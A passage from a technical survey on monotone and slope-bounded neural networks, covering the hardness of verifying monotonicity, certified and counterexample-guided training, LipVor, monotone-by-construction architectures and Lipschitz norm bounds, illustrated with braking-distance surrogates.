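3. For each clause, further units add up the three matching values and cut the sum off at 1.
4. With *m* clauses, the network adds up the clause values, subtracts *m* − 1 and applies ReLU. Call the result *g*. It equals 1 when every clause is true.
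5. The network has one more input *t*, between 0 and 1, and returns max(0, *g* − *t*).

If the formula is satisfiable, some input gives *g* = 1, and the output falls from 1 to 0 as *t* rises. If it is unsatisfiable, *g* is always 0, so the output is 0 for every *t*. The network is therefore non-decreasing in *t* exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, *g* is 0 even for fractional inputs. Rounding each *z* to 0 or 1 makes every variable true or false, and this assignment leaves at least one clause false. Every value in that clause was already 0 before rounding, so the total is at most *m* − 1 and the ReLU makes *g* equal 0. For example, take the contradictory clauses "*a*" and "not *a*". For *z* between 0 and 1, their values add up to |2*z* − 1|, which never exceeds 1, so *g* is always 0.

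The construction has about four units per variable and two per clause, so a large puzzle gives a network of manageable size. A monotonicity checker that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

Networks of identity units, which pass on their input unchanged, don't have this problem, because such a network is a linear model however many layers it has. A program can multiply its weight tables together and read off the sign of each coefficient in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The general problem is hard because ReLU units switch on and off.

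This check is easy only when the weights are known exactly. If each weight may vary within a small interval, perhaps because of memory faults or imprecise analogue hardware, the uncertain weights in one layer multiply those in the next. Wurm proves that verification then becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for identity units.

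Hardness results describe the worst case, and a trained network rarely encodes a logic puzzle. Still, Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption about computation, exact verification of ReLU networks remains hard on average when slight random noise is added to every weight. For networks with sigmoid units, Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is at least as hard as a class of problems about polynomials that experts believe are harder than co-NP.

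### Raising the penalty until the network passes

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* combines a penalty with an exact check. Training starts with a penalty weight of 1 and samples 1,024 fresh inputs from the box at each step. A solver then tries to prove that the lowest slope is at least zero. If it can't, the program multiplies the penalty weight by ten and trains again.

Fresh samples cover far more of the box than a fixed grid, but the network changes at every step, so most of the points were tested on earlier weights. The plain penalty always left the lowest slope slightly below zero, which only the solver detected. The method therefore uses a version of the penalty with a small extra constant.

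With 100 units in one hidden layer, the check took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core machine. An exact answer becomes impractical with about 1,000 on-off variables, but the solver can stop early and report its best lower bound, which is still a valid proof if it is nonnegative.

For deeper networks, the method divides the layers into pairs and requires each pair to be monotone. This guarantees that the whole network is monotone, because a chain of increasing functions is increasing, and the solver only has to check one pair at a time. Some monotone networks would fail this test, since two decreasing functions in a row also make an increasing one, so training applies the penalty to every pair as well.

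The trained networks were about as accurate as deep lattice networks, or slightly better, with fewer parameters:

| Task | Monotone inputs | Certified network | Deep lattice network | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffending | 4 of 13 | 68.8% correct | 67.9% | 23,112 against 31,403 |
| Comments on blog posts | 8 of 276 | error 0.158 | error 0.161 | 8,492 against 27,903 |
| Loan default | 5 of 28 | 65.2% correct | 65.1% | 8,502 against 29,949 |
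| Chest disease | 2 of 4, plus an X-ray image | 66.3% correct | 65.4% | 12,792 against 39,949 |

Several of these gaps are small, and the results are averages of only three runs. The comparison also doesn't include the same network trained without constraints, so it can't show how much the guarantee reduced accuracy.

The networks can be monotone without following simpler rules that would guarantee it. One such rule is that a ReLU network is increasing in a monotone input if the product of the weights along every path from that input to the output is nonnegative. In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths had a negative product. The negative paths never outweigh the positive ones anywhere in the box, but this can't be determined from their signs alone.

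### Learning from counterexamples

A solver can also return a pair of inputs that breaks monotonicity. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, by Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, uses such pairs to retrain a network and to correct its predictions afterwards. Their tool, COMET, works with any ReLU network.

The correction is a monotone envelope. Suppose *f* should increase with an input *x*. With the other inputs fixed, the upper envelope at *x* is the largest value *f* takes at *x* or below, and the lower envelope is the smallest value it takes at *x* or above. Both envelopes are monotone even if *f* is not. As *x* rises, the upper envelope is a maximum over more values, so it can't fall.

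In the four-unit example, the upper envelope stays at 2 from *x* = 2 until the network's output returns to 2 at *x* = 3⅓, and it passes through all six data points. The lower envelope stays at 1 from *x* = 1 to *x* = 3 and misses the data point at *x* = 2. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better, which here is the upper one. For braking distance, the upper envelope would also be the more cautious choice, since it never shortens an estimate. Neither envelope is steeper than the network, so a bound on the network's slope also applies to both envelopes.

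With several monotone inputs, the search for counterexamples must vary them all at once, because finding the worst counterexample for each input separately and taking the largest can give a function that isn't monotone.

The envelope replaces one very hard search with many smaller ones. For a network that predicts cars' fuel consumption, finding the worst violating pair anywhere in the domain took 48 minutes for a single monotone input. For a single prediction, *x* is fixed, so the solver only has to search the values below or above it, which added a few seconds. The time grew with the size of the network. A few seconds may be acceptable for a loan decision, but that is too slow for a surrogate that must update continually during a landing. The device that makes the predictions would also have to run the solver.

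The correction was needed because up to half of the examples in the fuel data had a counterexample, as did up to 98% in another dataset.

For retraining, COMET finds the worst counterexamples above and below each training point and adds them to the data. In regression tasks, it labels the point and its counterexamples with the average of the network's predictions for them. In the four-unit example, the point at 2 has a counterexample at 3, where the network returns 1, so both get the label 1.5. This flattens the dip but also lowers the correct prediction at 2. The labels are guesses, which COMET recomputes as the network changes.

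Retraining removed an average of 62% of the counterexamples in the test data, so it gives no guarantee without the envelope. Combining the two also reduced the error. On a housing dataset with crime rate as the monotone input, the mean squared error was 14.4 for the original network, 14.0 with the envelope alone and 11.1 with both. For fuel consumption with three monotone inputs, the error fell from 9.3 to 8.8. Sivaraman and colleagues used only three random splits for these datasets, and the results varied by about 2 or 3 between splits, so the smaller improvement could be due to chance.

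### LipVor: from sampled slopes to a proof

Exact searches of this kind rely on ReLU's straight pieces, so smooth activations such as tanh need another method. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) presents one called LipVor, which uses a bound on how fast the slope can change to extend the check from sampled points to the space between them.

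Suppose the network's output has a positive slope *s* in one input at some point, and this slope never changes by more than *C* times the distance moved. Then the slope stays positive at every distance less than *s*/*C* from that point. A positive slope at a sampled point therefore guarantees a positive slope throughout a ball around it. If these balls cover the whole box, the network is monotone in that input there.

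Checking whether balls cover a box is difficult in many dimensions. LipVor divides the box into Voronoi cells, each containing the inputs closest to one sampled point. If every ball reaches the farthest corner of its own cell, the balls cover the box. If one does not, the algorithm samples the slope at an uncovered corner and repeats the check. It stops when the balls cover the box or when it finds a point where the slope is too low.

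The first test used a network with 10 tanh units that predicted the temperature of a heated rod from position and time. Temperature should rise with time. Polo-Molina and colleagues trained the network on part of a set of 30 noisy measurements, with a penalty for breaking this rule at the training points, and accepted the result only when the penalty had reached zero. LipVor still found a violation after 22 steps, in a small region near the start of the heating. When it reached its limit of 700 steps, it had found 36 points that broke the rule and had certified 66% of the domain.

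They then retrained the network with a penalty at the counterexamples as well. This time LipVor certified the whole domain in 581 steps, and the mean test error fell slightly, from 0.0166 to 0.0158. The value of *C* for the first network was 17.58, so checking a point where the slope was 1 certified only a disc of radius 0.057 around it.

A second network, with two layers of five units, scored job applicants from four test results. It was trained on data from 274 applicants and explained about 83% of the variation in the test scores. LipVor certified it in 423 steps.

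The number of inputs limits the method. Polo-Molina and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of steps, which for a box with sides of length 1 is

(2(C + ε) / (√π · ε))ⁿ · Γ(n/2 + 1),

where *n* is the number of inputs, ε is the smallest slope that the user will accept, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the job-applicant network, with *C* = 0.91 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 34,000 steps, far more than the 423 it needed. With fifteen inputs and the same *C* and ε, the limit is about 10²⁰.

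LipVor also can't certify a monotone function that is flat somewhere, because a slope of zero gives a ball of radius zero. This limits its use for surrogates, where a flat region may be correct. For example, an aircraft's stopping distance might not depend on the state of one brake when the aircraft is barely moving.

### Computing a slope bound

The search for the lowest slope can also give a slope bound for a trained ReLU network. The program finds both the lowest and the highest slope in each input, and the larger of the two in size limits how fast the output can change in that direction. For the four-unit network between 0 and 6, the methods give:

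| Method | Lowest slope | Highest slope | Slope bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply the layers' stretching factors | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Treat each undecided unit as free | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Relaxed linear program | −2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Split at x = 3 and repeat | −1 | 3 | 3 |

All four bounds are valid. The first needs little enough computation to be used on very large networks. Tighter bounds need more, and Polo-Molina and colleagues note that computing the smallest slope bound exactly is NP-hard even for simple architectures.

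With several inputs, the program can combine the separate limits as in a linear model. The combined limit is always valid, but it may be higher than necessary, because the slopes in different inputs can be steepest at different places.

A loose slope bound can still be useful in a way that a loose monotonicity bound isn't. If the true bound on a braking surrogate is 35 metres per metre per second and the program proves 50, an engineer can still use 50 to calculate a worst-case effect for an error in the speed reading. But a lower bound of −0.1 on a slope that should be nonnegative doesn't prove monotonicity.

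LipVor needs a curvature bound, which limits how fast the slope can change. For one hidden layer of tanh units and a linear output, each unit adds at most 0.77 (the largest second derivative of tanh) times the product of three sizes: its output weight, its weight on the input in question, and the length of its input weight vector. For deeper networks, Polo-Molina and colleagues derive a recursive formula that includes the squares of the later layers' stretching factors. A layer that stretches distances by 10 can therefore raise the bound a hundredfold, and a higher bound makes every ball smaller. LipVor can't certify ReLU networks because they have no curvature bound.

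### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Wurm (2026) points out that a general verifier can check monotonicity, so no special solver is needed. The verifier runs two copies of the network with the same inputs except for one, which is higher in the second copy, and checks whether the second output can be lower. Improvements in general verifiers therefore also improve monotonicity checks. The main kinds that can settle every case, given enough time, use logical solvers, mixed-integer programming, or branch and bound with fast estimates of each unit's range. An annual international competition compares them.

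Most verification work checks a local property, such as whether small changes to one photograph can alter its label. Many ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout such a small region, so the solver can treat them as fixed. Checking monotonicity over a whole box leaves far more units undecided, and the number of undecided units affects the difficulty more than the number of weights does. The blog-comment network above has 8,492 parameters, but it has 276 inputs, so each unit in its first layer needs at least 277 parameters and that layer can have at most 30 units.

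The published checks of complete boxes therefore involve small networks. The 4-second check was run on a network with 100 units in a hidden layer, and the 48-minute search on a standard network for a small dataset. Vidot's ten-hour analysis covered 59 units, but it also mapped the violating regions rather than only detecting them. An exact check is realistic for a surrogate with a few dozen units and a handful of inputs, but not for one with thousands of undecided units, unless its training makes simple bounds tight enough.

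A certificate covers only one set of weights and one box, so any retraining requires a new check. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round. Wurm cites work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showing that verification with a computer's limited number of digits is PSPACE-complete when specifications are written in terms of bits. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder still.

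## Can a network be built so that it is always monotone?

If a network has no negative weights and its activations never decrease, it is monotone at every input, whatever the training data, so nobody has to search the input box for violations, even if the network is large. But with ReLU, this rule also excludes many monotone functions, so researchers have developed other designs that can represent them.

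### Non-negative weights preserve order

A layer turns its inputs *x* into σ(*Wx* + *b*), where σ is the activation. Take a second input *x*′ that is at least as large as *x* in every entry. If no weight is negative, then for each unit *i*,

(Wx′ + b)ᵢ − (Wx + b)ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0,

because every term is a product of two non-negative numbers. The activation never decreases, so every unit outputs at least as much for *x*′ as for *x*. These outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the same argument applies there, and so on up to the final output. The offsets *b* cancel, so they can have either sign.

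Bahmani keeps each weight non-negative by letting gradient descent adjust an unrestricted number and using its square as the weight. Absolute values and exponentials also work. Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, as the certified networks in the last section showed.

The proof also holds when a computer rounds its results. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounded additions and multiplications by non-negative weights still preserve order. This requires that the program always add the terms in the same sequence and that the activation function, as computed, never decrease as its input increases.

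### Decreasing inputs and inputs without a constraint

An input that should lower the output, such as braking deceleration in a model of stopping distance, gets negative or zero weights in the first layer. The weights in later layers stay non-negative. This is equivalent to reversing the sign of the input before it enters the network.

Some inputs have no expected direction, such as the left-right difference in burst brakes. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) lets the first-layer weights on such inputs take either sign. A negative weight on an input *u* is equivalent to a positive weight on −*u*, so the network's output is in effect non-decreasing in two inputs, *u* and −*u*. When *u* changes, one rises and the other falls, so monotonicity does not constrain the output.

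This means that a design that can approximate every increasing function can also handle partially monotone ones. Suppose *f*(*x*, *u*) increases in *x*, and its slope in *u* is never more than 2*L* in size. Then

F(x, p, q) = f(x, (p − q)/2) + L(p + q)

increases in *x*, *p* and *q*, and setting *p* = *u* and *q* = −*u* gives back *f*(*x*, *u*).

### With ReLU, the network is also convex

ReLU is convex. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does taking the larger of a convex function and zero. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is therefore convex. Its slope never decreases as you move in any direction, so it can't represent a function that rises and then levels off.

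Take min(*x*, 1) on the interval from 0 to 2. Its values at 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1. A convex function *f* satisfies *f*(1) ≤ (*f*(0) + *f*(2))/2. If *f* stays within *e* of min(*x*, 1), then *f*(1) is at least 1 − *e*, *f*(0) is at most *e*, and *f*(2) is at most 1 + *e*. Therefore

1 − e ≤ (e + 1 + e)/2 = 1/2 + e,

which means that *e* is at least 0.25. The straight line *x*/2 + 1/4 has exactly this error, so no network of this kind can do better than a linear model here, regardless of its width or depth. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give √*x* on the interval from 0 to 1 as another example, with an error of at least 1/8.

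Even some convex monotone functions are out of reach. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, prove that these networks can't approximate max(*x*₁, *x*₂) on the unit square. Raising *x*₂ can switch units on but never off, so it can never reduce the slope in *x*₁. This implies

f(1,1) − f(0,1) ≥ f(1,0) − f(0,0).

For the maximum, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. An approximation must close this gap by changing the four corner values, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 at one or more corners.

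### Activations that level off

A sigmoid activation rises in an S-shape from one constant level to another, so it is convex on the left and concave on the right. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that a network with sigmoids, non-negative weights and at most *d* hidden layers can approximate any continuous monotone function of *d* inputs on a box. Mikulincer and Reichman later showed that four layers are enough for any number of inputs if the units are thresholds, which jump from 0 to 1 and are almost the same as sigmoids with large weights.

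A sigmoid network with no negative weights has derivatives of every order, but it is hard to train. Without negative weights to cancel the positive ones, a unit's total input can easily become very large, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so gradient descent makes little progress. The output also levels off outside the data because every unit does. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) considers this a drawback when a model should continue a trend.

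### Min-max networks

In 1997, Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, found a way to get both convex and concave shapes from linear functions. The network computes many linear functions with non-negative weights and divides them into groups. It takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum over the groups:

y(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x − tₖⱼ).

Maxima and minima of increasing functions are increasing, so the network is monotone everywhere. For example, a network with two groups, one containing only *x* and the other only 1, computes min(*x*, 1) exactly.

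Sill proves that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on the unit box. The proof places a grid on the box and gives each grid point *s* its own group. That group returns the reference value *m*(*s*) as long as no input exceeds its value at *s*, and rises very steeply otherwise. Taking the minimum over the groups then gives the smallest reference value among the grid points above *x*, so the output lies between the reference values at the grid points just below and just above *x*. With *D* inputs, slopes of at most α and a grid spacing of δ, the error is at most *D*αδ.

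The resulting function looks like a staircase. If the reference function has one input and rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 1, and the allowed error is 0.01, the steep parts in Sill's construction have a slope of more than 100. A close monotone approximation can therefore be much steeper than the original function.

At any input, a single linear function determines the output, and gradient descent adjusts only that one. Igel (2023), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, finds that most of the functions often play no part after training, which leaves a coarse fit with very few pieces. Igel replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth versions. The smooth maximum of *a*₁, …, *a*_h is

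(1/β) · log(exp(βa₁) + … + exp(βa_h)),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most log(*h*)/β. Its slope is a weighted average of the slopes of all *h* functions, so every function receives some gradient and the result is still monotone. The output now has continuous derivatives, and by making β large the network can approximate everything that the original could. The largest weight on an input is also a bound on the slope in that input, for both versions.

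### Deep lattice networks

Deep lattice networks, introduced in 2017, combine many small lattices with linear layers and learned one-dimensional curves, instead of using one huge lattice. Each part is monotone, so the whole network is too.

These networks can approximate any function that min-max networks can. With the interpolation method that Gupta and colleagues use for large tables, a two-input lattice that stores 0 at its lowest corner and 1 at the other three returns the larger of its inputs. One that stores 1 only at its highest corner, and 0 elsewhere, returns the smaller. With rescaling, chains of these lattices can therefore compute any maximum or minimum.

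The original versions must be trained under the inequality constraints on neighbouring entries, which rules out unconstrained gradient descent. Igel notes that a later version, the hierarchical lattice layer, avoids this problem, but its size still grows exponentially with the number of monotone inputs. The output has kinks at the cell boundaries. In 2022, Runje and Shankaranarayana called deep lattice networks the most widely used method in practice, but criticised their rigid structure and large number of parameters.

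### Integrating a positive network

Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, start from the slope. They train a network *g* whose output is always positive and integrate it:

F(x, u) = ∫₀ˣ g(t, u) dt + β(u).

Here *x* is the monotone input and *u* is all the other inputs. The slope of *F* in *x* is *g*, which is always positive because of its final activation. The weights of *g* can therefore have any sign. The function β is another unconstrained network.

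Because *g* can approximate any continuous positive function on a bounded domain, *F* can approximate any increasing function of *x* with a continuous slope. The slope of *F* in *x* is also continuous. However, *F* is guaranteed to be monotone only in *x*. Adding a separate integral for each monotone input extends the guarantee to all of them if each *g* depends only on its own input and the unconstrained ones. The monotone inputs then can't interact with each other.

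The program computes the integral numerically, from the values of *g* at a finite number of points, and needs more points when *g* is steep. Training time grows with the number of points, although Wehenkel and Louppe found a way to keep memory use constant. The approximation can also break the guarantee. The crudest version uses only the midpoint and returns *x*·*g*(*x*/2). If *g* falls from 1 at *t* = 1 to 0.1 at *t* = 1.1, the computed value falls from 2 at *x* = 2 to 0.22 at *x* = 2.2. A more accurate method makes such errors smaller, but a strict guarantee for the program itself requires a bound on them.

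### Mixing activations

Runje and Shankaranarayana return to non-negative weights, but use three activations in each layer. With ReLU as the starting point, these are

max(0, z), min(0, z), and z limited to the range from −1 to 1.

The first is convex, the second is concave and the third is bounded. A single unit of the second kind can represent the earlier example, because min(*x*, 1) = 1 + min(0, *x* − 1). The proof that the design can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box uses only the third kind and up to *d* layers. In experiments, however, networks made mostly of the first two kinds were easier to train and more accurate. The output has kinks if the units are built from ReLU. If they are built from ELU, which equals *z* for positive *z* and exp(*z*) − 1 for negative *z*, the output's derivatives are continuous.

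Kim and Lee (2024), in *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks*, use exponentials as weights and limit the output of each unit on the monotone path to between 0 and 1. Inputs without a constraint pass through separate ordinary layers and join the monotone path later. For approximation, they rely on Mikulincer and Reichman's theorem about thresholds, although their own networks had only two hidden layers. Training took 28 seconds with 165 parameters and 32 seconds with 13,697. Large exponentials can push units into their flat regions at the start of training, so Kim and Lee start most weights near zero and give inactive units a small artificial gradient. The network's output has kinks, and it levels off when the monotone inputs become large.

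Sartor and colleagues prove that the bounded activation isn't necessary. Four layers are enough for any number of inputs if the activations alternate between levelling off on the left, like ReLU, and on the right, like min(0, *z*). To fit a set of monotone data points, their construction ranks the points by output value:

1. The first layer separates each point from every higher-ranked one with a flat boundary.
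2. The second layer combines these boundaries into a region for each point that contains it but no higher-ranked point.
3. The third layer uses these regions to test whether an input ranks at least as high as each point.
4. The output adds up the rises in value from each point to the next, none of which is negative.

One surprising consequence is that non-positive weights work better with ReLU than non-negative ones. Two sign reversals cancel, so an even number of layers still gives an increasing function, but it no longer has to be convex. For example,

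min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where both weights are −1.

Such networks can be hard to start training. If all the offsets are zero and all the inputs are positive, every unit in the first layer is off, so the weights receive no gradient. Sartor and colleagues let the weights have any sign and choose the activation to match each weight's sign. A positive weight *w* contributes *w*·ReLU(*x*), and a negative one contributes *w*·ReLU(−*x*). Both terms increase with *x*. Standard training then works without special starting values, and the derivatives are continuous if a smooth activation such as ELU replaces ReLU. It is an open question whether activations that never level off, such as leaky ReLU, can also work.

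### Splines on every connection

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network puts a learned spline on each connection instead of a single weight. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, make each spline monotone by using exponentials to keep its coefficients in order, as Pya and Wood do in additive models. The network combines the splines with positive weights, so it is monotone for every parameter setting and can be trained by ordinary gradient descent. A user can plot the curve on each connection. A fine enough spline can approximate a sigmoid, so with enough layers these networks can approximate whatever monotone sigmoid networks can. The cubic splines are smooth, but each connection also includes a ReLU term, which adds a kink.

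The splines have a fixed grid, and as with any spline, the monotonicity guarantee outside the grid depends on how the software extends the curve. This affects hidden layers too, because their inputs can leave the grid even when the network's inputs stay within their limits. Krasnov and colleagues leave partial monotonicity, in which only some connections are constrained, for future work.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* extends monotonicity to networks that process a sequence of inputs over time, such as a credit history. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) adapts min-max networks for safety verification.

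### What the constraint costs in size and depth

Mikulincer and Reichman show that a four-layer monotone threshold network with (*d* + 2)*n* units can pass through any *n* monotone data points with *d* inputs. For 10,000 points and fifteen inputs, this is 170,000 units. If the points form a rising sequence and all have different output values, the first layer alone needs about one unit per point, because each unit can change only once along the sequence, from off to on. For typical data, an unconstrained threshold network needs only on the order of *n*/*d* units, or several hundred in this example.

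To approximate every monotone function with slope bound *L* on the unit box to within ε, their construction uses

(d + 2) · (L√d/ε)^d

units. With fifteen inputs, *L* = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10²⁵. It is an upper limit for the hardest functions, and a typical surrogate may need far fewer.

They also prove that monotone networks can need exponentially more units than unconstrained ones. For one monotone function, an unconstrained threshold network needs a number of units that grows only polynomially with *d*, while a monotone threshold network needs at least exp(*d*^α) units, for some positive α, to get within 1/2 of the function. The function extends a logical function that circuits can compute efficiently only with negation. *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (2024) proves exponential lower bounds on the size of monotone networks whose units take maxima.

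The constraint can also require more depth. Bakaev and colleagues define a function recursively by *m*₀ = 0 and

mₙ = ReLU(xₙ + mₙ₋₁).

A ReLU network with non-negative weights needs *n* hidden layers to compute *m*ₙ exactly, while an unconstrained one needs only two because its negative weights can cancel unwanted pieces.

These results don't show that useful surrogates need enormous monotone networks. On a loan-default task with 28 inputs, Runje and Shankaranarayana's network was as accurate as the certified network, with 177 parameters instead of 8,502.

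### Accuracy compared with unconstrained networks

When the reference function really is monotone and the data are noisy or scarce, the constraint can improve accuracy. Sill predicted corporate bond ratings from ten financial ratios, with 150 training examples and 46 test examples, and averaged the results over 200 random splits:

| Model | Training error | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 3.45 | 4.09 |
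| Unconstrained network, 8 hidden units | 0.65 | 5.56 |
| Best unconstrained network, stopped early | 2.14 | 3.77 |
| Best min-max network | 2.44 | 3.43 |

The unconstrained network fitted the training data far better but did worse than a linear model on new data.

Kim and Lee found the same pattern with a standard artificial function whose output always rises with two of its five inputs. At the highest noise level, the unconstrained network's test error was almost seven times its training error, while the monotone network's errors were similar. The monotone network also had the lowest test error of the three networks they compared. A deterministic simulation has no noise to overfit, so the benefit for a surrogate could be smaller.

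The most recent comparison, by Krasnov and colleagues, used random increasing polynomials. With six inputs, their monotone network had a mean squared error of 0.05, the smooth min-max network had 0.02, and an unconstrained Kolmogorov–Arnold network had 16,063. The polynomials' values stay between 0 and 1, so the unconstrained network was typically wrong by more than 100. An ordinary ReLU network would probably do much better, so this result likely exaggerates the benefit of the constraint.

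Standard benchmarks mostly compare guaranteed networks with one another. These are the published results, using the best variant where there are several:

| Network | Reoffending, correct | Blog comments, error | Loan default, correct | Fuel consumption, squared error | Heart disease, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.3 | 89% |
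| Original min-max | 67.8% | 0.163 | 64.9% | 10.1 | 75% |
| Smooth min-max | 69.5% | 0.154 | 65.5% | 7.5 | 91% |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 0.161 | 65.1% | 13.3 | 86% |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2% | 0.154 | 65.3% | 8.4 | 89% |
| Kim and Lee | 69.3% | 0.150 | 65.0% | 7.4 | 88% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.3 | 94% |
| Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6% | 0.154 | 65.5% | 6.7 | 90% |

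The newer designs have similar scores on the three larger datasets. The heart data cover only 303 patients, so if a fifth of them form the test set, each patient changes the score by 1.6 percentage points. For fuel consumption, Krasnov and colleagues' score of 6.7 varied by 4.2 between runs. The table uses Sartor and colleagues' results for the sigmoid network, which are surprisingly good. Earlier papers reported only 67.3% for a network with non-negative weights on the reoffending task, so the quality of training may matter as much as the design.

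### Flat, steep or wrong between the data points

A monotone network can't contain the tent from the braking example, but it can still be a poor surrogate where it has no data. Let *c*(*z*) be an activation that limits *z* to the range from 0 to 1, and take

f(v) = 900 + 61·c(1000(v − 61)).

All the weights are positive, and the function matches the reference values of 900 metres at 60 metres per second and 961 metres at 62. From 60 to 61 it stays at 900 metres, although the correct distance at 61 is 930. It then rises by 61 metres over the next 0.001 metres per second. Beyond 62 it stays at 961 metres, so at 75 it underestimates the stopping distance by 445 metres.

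With more inputs, monotonicity also ties each prediction to fewer training points. If the prediction must increase with every input, a training point sets a lower limit on the prediction at a new point only if none of its inputs is higher than the new point's. With fifteen inputs drawn at random, one training point in 32,768 meets this condition on average, so most new points would have no such point among 10,000 training points. Unconstrained inputs reduce the number further, because a training point must match the new point's values for those inputs exactly.

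Outside the range of the training data, the prediction depends on the network's design. Networks with bounded activations level off, while min-max networks and networks with unbounded ReLU-type units can keep rising in a straight line. An integrated network also keeps rising, at the rate its positive network outputs there. None of these rates has to match the reference function's.

The sign constraint also does not limit how steep the network can be. If the activations have slopes of at most 1, multiplying the non-negative weight matrices gives a slope bound for each input, but training can make those weights arbitrarily large. Kitouni and colleagues' network avoids this by limiting the slope first and then adding a linear term to make the output monotone.

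## Can a network be built with a limit on its slope?

Limiting the size of the weights in each layer, not just their signs, limits how steep the whole network can be. The network's design guarantees this limit at every input.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

Suppose one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most *k*₁, and the next by at most *k*₂. Applying the two bounds in turn gives

‖f₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(f₁(y))‖ ≤ k₂ · ‖f₁(x) − f₁(y)‖ ≤ k₂k₁ · ‖x − y‖.

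For a layer σ(*Wx* + *b*), the offsets *b* cancel in the subtraction. The linear part stretches distances by at most the norm of *W*, written ‖*W*‖, which is the largest possible ratio of ‖*Wz*‖ to ‖*z*‖. ReLU and tanh have slopes of at most 1, so they add nothing. A network with *m* layers therefore has the slope bound

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_m‖.

The norm depends on how we measure distance. The last column below applies three common choices to the four-unit network from earlier, whose output weights are 1, −2, 4 and −2:

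| Distance between two inputs | Norm of a weight matrix | Bound for the four-unit network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest change in any one input | largest row sum of absolute weights | 1 × 9 = 9 |
| Straight-line distance | largest singular value | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Sum of the changes in all inputs | largest column sum of absolute weights | 4 × 4 = 16 |

This network has only one input, so the three distances are the same. All three bounds are valid but higher than the network's true maximum slope of 3.

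Keeping each of the *m* norms below λ^(1/*m*) keeps their product below a chosen cap λ. Whenever a weight matrix's norm exceeds its limit, Kitouni and colleagues divide the matrix by the ratio of the norm to the limit before using it. They got better results by dividing only the columns that were too large. Gradient descent adjusts a set of unrestricted weights, but the network always computes its output from the rescaled ones. After training, only the rescaled weights are needed, so a prediction takes no longer than in an ordinary network of the same size.

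### Why the choice of distance matters

If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs, a cap of λ keeps the slope in each input between −λ and λ, whatever the other slopes are. If distance is measured in a straight line, the squares of the slopes can add up to at most λ². If distance is the largest single change, the absolute slopes can add up to at most λ.

The sum is the most permissive of the three for a given λ. If fifteen readings are each wrong by one unit, the output may shift by up to 15λ, whereas a cap based on the largest change would allow only λ. Its advantage is that the user can set a separate limit for each input by changing the units. To limit the output's change to 40 metres for each metre per second of speed and 15 metres for each tonne of weight, an engineer can set λ = 1 and multiply the speed by 40 and the weight by 15 before they enter the network.

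### Capped ReLU networks cannot fit |x|

The absolute value of *x* is never steeper than 1, and two ReLU units compute it:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

But the product of the norms is 2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) proves that when the norm is the largest row sum, no ReLU network can compute |*x*| with a smaller product. The proof gives each function of one variable a score, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in its slope and the sizes of its slopes at the far left and far right. A straight line with slope 1 has a score of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Applying ReLU never raises the score, and the score of a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their scores multiplied by the absolute values of their weights. A network whose norms multiply to *k* therefore has a score of at most 2*k*. The score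 of |*x*| is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so *k* must be at least 2.

The four-unit network has a score of 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. Any ReLU network that computes the same function must have a product of at least 5, however we arrange its layers. The required product grows when a function goes up and down repeatedly. A sine wave is never steeper than 1, but each full cycle adds 4 to its score and so 2 to the required product.

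A similar problem arises with straight-line distance. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) study networks whose weight matrices have norms of at most 1 and whose activations act on one number at a time, never decrease and have slopes of at most 1. They prove that such a network must be linear if its slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU unit that is off has a slope of zero, so a network can reach its maximum slope everywhere only if the units that matter stay on, and those units then act linearly. Anil and colleagues saw this in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits with slopes capped at 10. The steepest slopes they measured were closer to 8, and in the worst case about a tenth of the units were always on.

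### Sorting instead of switching off

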